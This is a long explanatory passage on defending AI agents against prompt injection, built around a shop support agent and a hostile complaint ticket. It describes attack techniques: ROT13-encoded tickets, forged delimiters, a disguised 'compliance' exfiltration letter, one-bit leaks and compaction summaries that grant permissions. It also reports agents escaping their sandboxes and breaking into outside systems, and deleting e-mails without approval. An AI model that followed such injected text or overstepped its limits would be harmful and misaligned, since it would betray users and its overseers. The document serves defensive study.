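The simplest of these defences needs no training. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing untrusted text so that the model can recognise where it came from. In the shop, the agent program would change the complaint after the ticket reader returns it and before it enters the prompt. The standing instructions would describe the change and tell the model never to obey anything marked this way.

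Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that a complaint reads "My^parcel^came^nine^days^late". Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but can be decoded by capable models. All three leave the model's parameters unchanged, so they depend on the model correctly using a cue in its context.

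On GPT-3.5 Turbo, datamarking cut the success rate of planted instructions in a summarising task from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 and the planted instructions were only to answer with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo also did worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, because it made mistakes in decoding.

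Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can type the closing one and continue as if they were the operator. Some codes, such as ROT13, also fail. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker can therefore write the ticket in ROT13 and let the shop's own program turn it into plain English. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker for each query. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*^*k*, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. This protects the marker from forgery, but an attacker can still write something so persuasive that the model obeys it even though it is marked.

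### The instruction hierarchy: training on a ranking of sources

Models can also learn a ranking of sources in training, so the operator doesn't have to explain it in each prompt. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method at OpenAI. The company's current order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, tool. The ticket arrives as a tool result, so it ranks lowest. The training takes effect after the model has read the ticket, when it chooses its next step.

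Wallace and colleagues trained a model to follow lower-ranked instructions when they agree with higher-ranked ones and to ignore them otherwise. For instructions that agree, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For instructions that conflict, they added a hostile instruction at a lower rank and trained the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction.

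"The Instruction Hierarchy" (2024) notes that a model could avoid injection by never following lower-ranked text, but it would be much less useful. The first version of its training nevertheless treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as hostile. An agent trained this way might ignore an honest customer whose message, returned by a tool, asks for a refund to her card rather than her store account. The main argument for model-side defence is that a model can learn to tell her request from an attacker's, and the 2024 training did not teach this for tool results.

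Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state OpenAI's ranking as a rule. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the set that the *i*-th source allows, counting from the most trusted. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets have any response in common, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they have none.

Each source can narrow the responses allowed by the sources above it, but it can't allow a response they ruled out. The shop's instructions rule out discussing one customer with another, the staff member's request limits the responses to those that deal with ticket 4417, and the customer's preference for her card narrows them further. If a ticket contains a demand for another customer's address, no allowed response can meet it, so the model should ignore the demand.

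If the shop's instructions do not mention audits, a request to send records to an auditor may not conflict with any higher-priority instruction, so the rule, taken literally, would not block it. Wallace and colleagues address this by also treating unrelated instructions as hostile, but the model then has to judge which instructions relate to the task without a formula for doing so.

IH-Challenge training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns to favour those that score well. Each exercise has a trusted instruction, such as an order never to reveal a PIN, and an empty slot for a less trusted message. An attacking model writes a message for the slot and revises it several times based on the responses of the model in training. The model in training then answers the final version repeatedly, and a short Python program checks each answer against the trusted instruction.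 OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains that a judging model would make mistakes, and that complicated tasks would make it hard to tell whether a model had failed to rank the instructions or failed to understand them.

Models also learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password appears. Guo and colleagues therefore added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure. Without these requests, the model's average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and its helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

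The exercises are much simpler than an agent's work, yet the training carried over to other settings. When GPT-5 Mini had a safety policy in its system message, the training reduced its unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7%. This supports OpenAI's claim that improving how a model ranks instructions can bring several benefits. The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

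Other researchers have varied the training signal. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions at five levels and penalises a violation more heavily when it overrides a higher level. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) builds its training examples from pairs of text-processing instructions and runs a program for each instruction to produce the right and the wrong answer.

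All of this training depends on correct role labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns that any text with a privileged label has more influence over a model, and describes attacks that forge such labels inside tool results. If the shop's program pasted the ticket into the staff member's message, the training would give the attacker's text more influence over the model.

### StruQ and SecAlign: separate channels for instructions and data

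*StruQ* (2024) reduces the ranking to two channels, one for instructions and one for data. A program in front of the model joins them with reserved markers and deletes any copy of those markers from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary by typing it. The researchers train the model on examples where the data contains a planted instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The deletion is a fixed rule that works every time, but the model learns to respect the boundary through training and may not always do so.

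*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the two channels but changes the training. Each example has a prompt *x* with a planted instruction, a good answer *y*⁺ that follows the trusted instruction, and a bad answer *y*⁻ that follows the planted one. The method, called direct preference optimization, minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] ).

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from its original state during training. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. StruQ training shows the model only good answers, whereas SecAlign training also shows it bad answers to avoid.

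In the shop, the front program would put the ticket in the data channel, and the training would again take effect at the model's next step. A company that rents its model usually cannot add this defence itself, because doing so requires controlling the prompt format and changing the model's parameters. The method also suits a fixed task, such as summarising a document, better than it suits handling a ticket whose author may make legitimate requests. The original papers reported that hand-written attacks almost never succeeded, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found both defences weaker on more varied tasks.

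### Adversarial training against automated attackers

A model learns little from attacks it already resists, so the laboratories build attackers that keep finding new attacks. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker writes a hostile text and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the text several times before it settles on a final version. It has an advantage over outsiders because they cannot see the agent's full reasoning. OpenAI then trains the agent to ignore the hostile text and do what the user asked, giving priority to the attacks that still work.

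Shi and colleagues describe how they trained Gemini 2.5 to resist hostile text. They first wrote varied conversations in which an agent uses tools and handles private data. They then used automated search to produce many thousands of hostile texts that made the model leak the data. Finally, to get examples of the right behaviour, they ran the model again with a warning after the hostile text. A second model, which was given the user's request but not the hostile text, helped them discard any response that still followed the attacker's instructions. They trained Gemini on the remaining responses.

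Anthropic rewards Claude during training for identifying and refusing injections in simulated web pages, including injections that sound urgent or official. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company adds each new successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models and filters. It finds these attacks through automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use.

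In the support agent, adversarial training takes effect at the same point as the hierarchy, when the model has the ticket in its context and is choosing a tool, but its training examples include whole tasks with tools and private data. Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks, though adversarial training is commonly believed to cause one. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, so a laboratory cannot rely on general improvements in its models to solve the problem.

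### Classifiers that read tool results first

A classifier can examine the ticket separately before the model acts on it. Developers train it on hostile and harmless texts to estimate how likely a new text is to contain an attack. Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context for written commands, hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons. When its classifiers detect a likely attack in a tool result, they add a warning for Claude to treat the content with suspicion and check with the user if necessary.

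A warning has an advantage over blocking because attacks are rare. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 is hostile and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest tickets, a rate that Shi and colleagues allowed for one of their filters but considered high. Out of 10,000 tickets, it would flag about 100 honest ones and at most one attack. Blocking every flagged ticket would turn away about 100 honest customers, whereas a warning lets the agent continue, with more care if the model heeds it.

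OpenAI is more sceptical of such filters. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that they usually miss fully developed attacks, which resemble ordinary business letters. One attack from 2025 followed up on materials from a recent meeting, listed some routine tasks, and claimed that the assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that recognising such an attack is as hard as recognising a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context to do so. Narisetty and colleagues add that a filter built on a language model is itself open to injection. Anthropic and OpenAI agree more than this suggests, since Anthropic uses its classifiers alongside a trained model and has another classifier check proposed actions.

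### How far the laboratories expect to get

None of the three companies claims that training will end prompt injection. OpenAI called a full solution unlikely and compared injection to online scams, which persist even as people and companies get better at stopping them. It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that injection was "far from a solved problem", and in 2026 still called it "a moving target". It retired one test because no attack succeeded against its newer models, then adopted a harder one on which some attacks succeeded. Google's 2025 report cites an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully remove the weakness, and adds that nobody can list every possible attack.

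AI companies keep investing in training because it stops attacks in practice. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that most attempts it knew of to steal information through ChatGPT failed because the model refused. The true share may be lower, since OpenAI can count only the attempts it notices. For cases where the model doesn't refuse, OpenAI built a check called Safe Url, which detects when the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee, but says such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

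### The objection that nothing guarantees a learned boundary

A prepared statement in SQL keeps data separate from commands for every possible input, but training cannot guarantee this for a language model. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it handles the training examples correctly. Developers hope it will handle other texts the same way, but attackers look for texts where it fails. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements showing that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes a model separate instructions from data. Willison (2024) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who tested an early model with hierarchy training and concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary".

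The objection is correct that training offers no guarantees, and the laboratories largely concede this. But it does not show that training is useless, and Narisetty and colleagues accept model-side defence as one layer among several. The laboratories can reply that fixed rules also have a gap, because they do not account for intent. A limit on recipients stops the support agent from sending records to a stranger, but not from sending the right customer a harmful message. The shop needs fixed rules for harms it can specify in advance and the model's judgement for the rest.

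Adding more layers of the same kind has limited benefit. Guo and colleagues gave their trained model extra reminders of the ranking and had a second model check or rewrite its answers. Against a fixed set of attacks, these additions brought little further protection, and some made the model both less secure and less capable. A monitor slowed an attacker that kept learning from its failures, but the monitor was a copy of the model it was checking, so a text that misled one could mislead the other. A limit on recipients avoids this weakness because it does not depend on the ticket's text.

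## Enforcing rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that companies should confine the model inside an agent the way an operating system confines the programs it runs. The operating system blocks any request a program lacks permission to make, whether the cause is a bug, a virus or a careless user. The shop would likewise use fixed rules to limit what the agent can do after a ticket has misled the model.

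### The model as an untrusted process

According to the paper, training alone is unlikely to make the model reliable enough. It cites image classifiers, which researchers spent years training to withstand altered pictures while attackers kept finding new alterations that worked. A language model can also respond differently to the same ticket. Training still helps because it leaves less misbehavior for the outer rules to stop, but the system's security should not depend on it.

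Security should depend instead on a trusted computing base (TCB), the set of components that must work correctly for the system to be secure. In the shop, these are the operating system, the sandbox, the written policy and the reference monitor, which checks every protected action against the policy and cannot be bypassed. The model, the tools and the tools' results are outside the TCB, except for any part of a tool that does the checking. Engineers try to keep the TCB small because a mistake anywhere in it can undo the protection.

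Complete mediation means every request crossing the security boundary goes through the check. If the shop's monitor inspects refund calls, but the agent also has a general command tool that can reach the payment server, the monitor protects very little.

Another old principle, Kenneth Biba's integrity rule from the 1970s, assigns levels of trustworthiness to components and data. A component may not read data below its own level or write to data above it. Under this strict rule, an agent trusted to issue refunds could not read a stranger's ticket. A milder version lets a component read less trusted data but lowers the component's level to match, so the agent could read the ticket but would then lose the right to issue refunds. Several recent designs avoid this dilemma by splitting the agent so that the part that reads the ticket does not choose the actions.

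### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these principles to eleven real attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and ChatGPT. The table shows how many attacks broke each principle.

| Principle | Attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: private data must not reach unauthorised places | 11 | Copilot put private data into a link, which sent it to the attacker when the user clicked |
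| Least privilege: a component gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 | Devin, a programming agent, had a tool that could expose all its files to the internet |
| Complete mediation: every request goes through the check | 3 | DeepSeek's chat service processed encoded content that its input filter had missed |
| Tamper resistance: an attacker cannot alter the TCB | 2 | Amp, a programming agent, could edit the settings that limited it |
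| Allowance for human weakness: the design expects people to make mistakes | 2 | A web page talked a computer-using agent into running a command, adapting a trick used on people |

These counts come from the paper's table. The paper's notes on individual cases differ slightly; for example, they add least privilege for the attack on ChatGPT's memory.

All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, which suggests that the shop should first control where its data can go. But the sample is a poor guide to how common each failure is, because ten of the attacks come from the published work of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose site Embrace The Red is among the paper's affiliations. The paper also classified the attacks in hindsight. The principle is also hard to apply in practice. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required approval for many commands that could send data out, but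 exempted a network-testing command that could also do so. For Copilot, the paper acknowledges that nobody could list every safe web address.

### Six designs that restrict the agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six designs based on the rule that untrusted input must not be able to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees, so each design limits what an agent can do.

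An action selector uses the model only to translate a request into one of a few fixed actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. The result does not go back to the model. Because the model does not read tickets, their content cannot mislead it, but the agent also cannot respond to that content.

In plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, and the program allows only those calls. A hostile ticket cannot add a call, but it can still change the text of an e-mail that the plan includes. The drawback is that the agent cannot change its plan when it learns something unexpected.

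Map-reduce suits a large set of documents. A separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A second step then combines the answers. A malicious file can corrupt only the answer about that file, but no model can compare the full texts.

In the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a privileged model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. An ordinary program stores the quarantined model's answers as named variables. The privileged model can pass these variables to a tool but cannot read their contents, so it has to plan without that information.

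Code-then-execute lets the model write a whole program instead of a list, with calls to tools and to quarantined models. The program is more flexible, but the model still has to write it before the data arrives, and hostile data can still corrupt the values the program handles.

Context minimisation protects against hostile text in the user's own message. After the model has turned a customer's request into a database query, the system deletes the request and lets the model write its reply from the results. A customer who adds a demand for a large discount cannot influence the quotation, but the reply also cannot reflect anything else in the message.

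Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the designs to ten kinds of agent. They match a customer-service chatbot with the action selector and context minimisation. The shop's agent has to do more than such a chatbot because it must act on complaints written in free text.

### The support agent under CaMeL

CaMeL (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) combines two models with a written program and checks where every value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the system, describes CaMeL's parts, which the following example applies to the shop.

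A staff member asks the agent to deal with ticket 4417. The privileged model sees this request, the shop's standing instructions and the tool descriptions, but not the ticket. It writes a plan in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
ticket   = read_ticket(4417)
days     = ask_quarantined("How many days late?", ticket.text)
customer = lookup_customer(ticket.account)
if days > 7:
    issue_refund(ticket.order, customer.shipping_fee)
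    send_email(customer.email, "We have refunded your fee.")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan. At the second line, it gives the complaint to the quarantined model, which returns a number of days. The interpreter stores every value with tags that record its sources and permitted readers. The account and order numbers come from the shop's system, which filled them in when the customer logged in. The number of days comes from the complaint, so its source is whoever wrote the ticket. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny".

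Now suppose the ticket is the hostile one, with an instruction to send recent customers' records to an outside address. The quarantined model reads the ticket and may treat the instruction as legitimate, but it has no tools, and the plan uses its answer only as a number of days. No line of the plan fetches other customers' records or sends anything to an outside address. The ticket cannot add such a line, because the privileged model finished the plan before the program opened the ticket.

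The ticket can still corrupt the number. If it makes the quarantined model answer 30 for a parcel that arrived on time, the shop refunds a fee it does not owe. The loss is limited to eight dollars because the plan takes the amount from the customer's record. Taking the delivery date from the courier's record would prevent this loss too.

A careless plan gives an attacker more control. Suppose the privileged model had taken the reply address from the complaint, since customers sometimes write from a new address, and had included details from the customer's record in the reply. A hostile ticket could then supply the attacker's address. The record's tags list only the staff and the customer as permitted readers, so a policy can deny any e-mail that sends its contents to someone else. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox cannot make this distinction. A sandbox that permits e-mail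 also permits a plausible e-mail containing private data.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

CaMeL keeps the planning model away from all tool results that might be hostile. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the planning model see the trustworthy parts of a result and hides the rest. It attaches two labels to messages, tool results and variables. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be public, secret, or a list of the people who may read the data.

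When data from several sources mix, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A text based on one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If two sources have different readers, only people on both lists may read the result:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose Ana, Ben and the customer are allowed to read the customer's record, and Ana, Ben and the finance manager are allowed to read an internal note about refunds. Only Ana and Ben can read a summary of both, so the agent cannot e-mail the summary to the customer.

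FIDES checks the labels when the model proposes a tool call. A consequential call, such as a refund, needs a trusted label on both the call and its arguments. A call that sends data out is allowed only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. Under this second check, a hostile ticket could still cause an e-mail, but the e-mail would contain only data its recipient was already allowed to see.

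With these rules alone, the support agent could do very little, because once the complaint entered the context, every call the model proposed would count as untrusted, including the eight-dollar refund. To avoid this, if adding a field of a tool result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model would see the order number and the name of the variable holding the complaint. It could pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about the complaint. It could also open the variable, but the context would then become untrusted and the policy would refuse refunds for the rest of the run.

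Costa and colleagues deliberately relax the rules so that the agent can do more. A policy may require a trusted recipient for an e-mail but accept untrusted text in the body. It may also accept an untrusted answer if the answer is small enough. The program can restrict the quarantined model to answering true or false or choosing from a short list, and it records the type of answer in the label. A true-or-false answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, so the policy can allow a refund to depend on it.

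Even a one-bit answer can cost money if an attacker writes a ticket that changes it from "on time" to "late". Each additional question gives the attacker more control. If the agent asks 20 yes-or-no questions about a ticket, the attacker can choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of answers. The policy therefore needs to limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer.

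Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) argue in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that such exceptions are hard to audit. When a small answer passes the check, a reviewer cannot tell from that run whether it was the intended exception or a leak. Garby and colleagues also point out that Costa and colleagues left this exception out of their tests.

Labels also record where data came from, not whether the model used it sensibly. In one FIDES test, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted, so the program hid them from the model. The model judged a large payment suspicious from the amounts alone and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the model had read only trusted data.

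### Progent: a written policy for one ticket

Progent requires fewer changes to an agent than CaMeL or FIDES, because it only has to inspect tool calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write permissions as rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. In a simplified version of their notation, the policy for ticket 4417 could look like this:

```
allow read_ticket      when id == 4417
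allow lookup_customer  when account == "C-2093"
allow issue_refund     when order == "A-7731" and amount <= 50
allow send_email       when to == "maria@example.com"
```

Progent blocks any call that matches no rule, so the policy needs no line to deny everything else. Progent applies rules that forbid calls before rules that allow them. When it blocks a call, it can end the run or ask the user, but by default it returns an explanation to the model so that the agent can continue with the task.

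If the hostile ticket causes the model to try to look up other accounts or write to an outsider, Progent blocks the calls. It would not block a rude or misleading e-mail to Maria, or a 50-dollar refund when the shop owes 8 dollars. The conditions check only the arguments of the current call, so the shop still needs its daily limit on refunds.

Writing a new policy by hand for every ticket would take longer than answering the ticket. In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The request "Deal with ticket 4417" contains only enough information to write the first of the four rules above. The agent learns the account, order and address only by reading the ticket, which an attacker may have written, so the attacker may influence the proposed changes.

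Progent therefore checks each proposed change. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. If a new policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

it only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise *P*′ allows at least one call that *P* blocks, and it needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, makes the comparison. It looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not. If the change lowers the refund limit from 50 dollars to 20, there is no such call. If it adds an outside address to the e-mail rule, there is one. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if a ticket fools the model that writes the policy.

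The protection is only as good as the approval, which can come from a person or an automatic setting. In their main tests, Shi, He and colleagues accepted every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because automatic updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver largely addresses the second criticism if someone examines the expansions, but it cannot show that the initial policy was right.

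Developers can build Progent into the agent's program, or users can place it as a proxy between the agent and its tool servers. The proxy requires no change to the agent, but it does not cover the agent's built-in tools, so it does not achieve complete mediation for agents that have them.

### Turning a vague request into a rule

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent can reliably enforce a rule once they have one. Deriving the right rule from a request such as "deal with ticket 4417" is harder, because the staff member who wrote it may or may not have meant to authorise a refund, a replacement parcel or a goodwill voucher.

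*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a correct policy should agree with the request on every decision in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because requests are ambiguous. An instruction not to share sensitive data, for example, does not define which data are sensitive. The paper divides the problem into three unsolved parts: defining the terms that requests leave open, restricting the form of requests and policies so that a program can compare them more reliably, and limiting how far a generated policy can depart from the request.

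The case for outside enforcement is weakest when a language model writes the policies. The paper rejects a language model as a guard because its behaviour is unpredictable, but a system such as Progent uses one to write the guard's instructions. The paper acknowledges this difficulty and argues that explicit policies are still an improvement. A person can read a policy and see why it blocked a call, and a program can check it against a specification. An engineer who removes a permission also knows that the change allows nothing new, whereas further training of a model gives no such assurance. Progent's model writes the first policy before the agent has read any outside text, so a hostile ticket cannot influence that policy.

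A company with a narrow task can avoid most of the problem. The shop receives only a few kinds of complaint, so an engineer can write a template for each and let the program fill in the account, order and address from the customer's login. This matches Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' advice to build restricted agents. This approach helps little with a general assistant whose user may ask for anything.

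### Spreading labels and useful instructions

Information-flow control is difficult to apply to language models because they mix everything in their context. The program usually cannot determine which inputs affected an answer, so it has to apply the labels of all of them. After enough steps, nearly all data is labeled untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

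The paper suggests three lines of research. Researchers could estimate how much each source contributed to an answer instead of applying every label in full. They could also remove an input to see whether the model's action changes, or trace how information moves inside the model. Costa and colleagues describe a related method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. If the model proposed the same refund without the complaint in its context, the refund could keep its trusted label. These methods would make labels more useful, but estimates of influence can be wrong, and an attacker might learn to exploit the errors.

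Even with accurate labels, the policy would block some legitimate work. Many banking tasks in the FIDES tests require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to schedule a payment. As Costa and colleagues intended, the policy blocks these tasks because the file is untrusted. The shop can handle a simple preference by letting the quarantined model choose between "card" and "store account", but an agent that has to learn a new programming interface from its documentation cannot reduce what it reads to a short list of options.

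*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that information-flow control has long allowed exceptions. Endorsement treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, and declassification releases selected secrets. A digital signature on the documentation could justify an endorsement, although it proves only who published the text, not that the text is safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) combines endorsement with plans that take the labels into account, so the agent needs human approval less often. Someone still has to decide which exceptions are safe, which the position paper calls a longstanding challenge.

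### What an observer can still infer

An agent can also reveal a secret without sending it. If it e-mails a customer only when an account balance is high, sending the e-mail discloses something about the balance, regardless of the text. FIDES does not block such implicit flows. Blocking them would rule out nearly every outwardly visible action after the agent had read private data. The support agent, for example, could not e-mail a customer after looking up the customer's record. Costa and colleagues also leave out side channels such as the timing of calls and the length of network messages.

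CaMeL tracks some implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. The first arises when a program changes a variable only under a condition that depends on a secret. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the change happens. Otherwise, the variable keeps its public label, even though the lack of a change also reveals something about the secret. A later step can then use the variable to decide whether to send an e-mail.

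The second gap is in the software around the interpreter. When a policy blocks a plan, an ordinary Python loop outside the tracked part can try again. Whether the policy blocked an attempt may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it. An attacker who can adapt the attempts could recover the whole secret.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* also criticises the use of Python, because features such as exceptions and reflection, which lets a program inspect itself, make information flows hard to analyse. It recommends a language designed for security. Garby and colleagues built such a language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label and every endorsement appears explicitly in the program. Their computer-checked proof shows that secret or untrusted inputs cannot influence results they should not affect, even when an agent writes and runs its own code. The proof does not rule out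 leaks through whether a program finishes.

These leaks matter less to the shop than direct disclosure, because an attacker who learns one bit from each ticket would need many tickets to steal a customer table, and the shop can limit how often anyone tries. The leaks matter more when a single bit is valuable, such as whether a particular person is a customer.

### Agents that attack their container

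A capable agent might also break out of the system that confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their separate sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face's systems while some of the model's own safeguards were switched off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, they used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

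According to the paper, however, the containment did not follow the principles. The package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, which violated complete mediation. It let separate runs write to shared storage, which violated secure information flow. It also gave agents general internet access when they needed only packages, which violated least privilege.

This explains the incident but offers limited reassurance, because almost any escape can be described afterwards as a failure to apply a principle. Engineers need to find every escape path in advance, and OpenAI's engineers did not. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services, and recommends small, purpose-built components. The shop would have to examine every service that its sandboxed agent can reach, including the log collector, as closely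 as it examines the refund tool.

### When the program summarises a long conversation

A rule in the operator's policy stays the same however long the agent runs, but instructions in the conversation can change during compaction. In this step, a program such as Codex shortens a long conversation by replacing earlier turns with a model-written summary. The summary can omit the user's restrictions or add permissions the user never gave.

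*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests the first problem. A user asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had omitted the restriction. Repeating the restriction after compaction reduced the share of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13%.

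*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a wider test in which summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. Extracting the constraints separately and keeping them fixed preserved most of them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) offers the explanation that an agent can reread its files to recover the state of its work, but the user's rules exist only in the context. A reference monitor solves this problem for any restriction that somebody has written as a policy, such as a ban on deletion without the user's approval.

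The second problem affects the monitor itself if it derives its policy from the conversation. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. Each time, the program inserted the resulting summary as a user message. A system such as Progent, which reads the latest user message to find out what the user wants, can therefore mistake the summary for the user's own words.

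Suppose Progent blocks the e-mail that the hostile ticket requested, and the conversation later grows long enough to be compacted into a summary. The summary may list the blocked e-mail as unfinished work. When the staff member types "continue", Progent may use the summary to derive a new policy that wrongly allows an e-mail to the attacker, and then enforce that policy correctly.

Fei and colleagues tested this with banking tasks. When a summary replaced the user's request, the new policy allowed the attacker's transfer in 17 of 30 runs. When the same kind of summary arrived as a tool result, the policy allowed it in none of 28. The released version of Progent derives its policy only once per session, so Fei and colleagues had to change it to produce this failure. They had a practical reason for the change, since the agent completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a single fixed policy,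 compared with 41 of 60 when it received a new policy for each request.

Better summaries solve only part of the problem, because the strongest models tended to mark injected instructions as suspicious but rarely marked false data. In one test, the user had already named the account for a rent payment, and an attacker's notice presented a different account as an ordinary fact. Policies based on the summary accepted the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's own words never accepted it.

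Fei and colleagues prove that no system that sees only the text can fully avoid this. Let *p*_L be the probability that the policy accepts a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's forgery. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(*P*_L, *P*_A).

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between legitimate and forged texts. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if a reader could always tell them apart. If the distance is 0.1 and the policy accepts 95% of legitimate texts, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. A better prompt or a more capable model cannot change this limit, because neither provides the missing information about who wrote the text.

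Their solution keeps that information. When a user's message arrives, the program attaches a cryptographic tag that an attacker cannot forge. During compaction, it copies the user's messages word for word and records their full order. The agent continues from the summary, but the policy writer sees only the tagged messages. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the program installs a policy that allows nothing. An attacker who interferes can therefore stop the agent's work but cannot give it new permissions. In 40 attacked runs with this protection, the agent completed none of the attacker's actions.

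The tags protect only what the user wrote. The request "Deal with ticket 4417" contains no address or amount, so the agent has to get these elsewhere, and the policy is only as safe as that source. The shop can designate its customer database as trusted and take the address from there instead of from the complaint. It should also write its general limits, such as the ban on refunds above 50 dollars, into the policy, where no summary can change them.

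## Recording and monitoring what agents do

When the support agent pays a permitted refund to the wrong customer, the shop needs a record of the run to notice the mistake, explain it and get the money back. Practitioners who prioritize observability argue that a company must be able to see what an agent did because it cannot foresee every way the agent will fail.

### Why the path matters

The support agent's code does not set the order of its steps, so an engineer cannot reconstruct a run by reading the code. Mishra and Sharad (2026) point out in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that an agent given the same request twice may call different tools, go back after a failed step, or pass part of the work to other agents.

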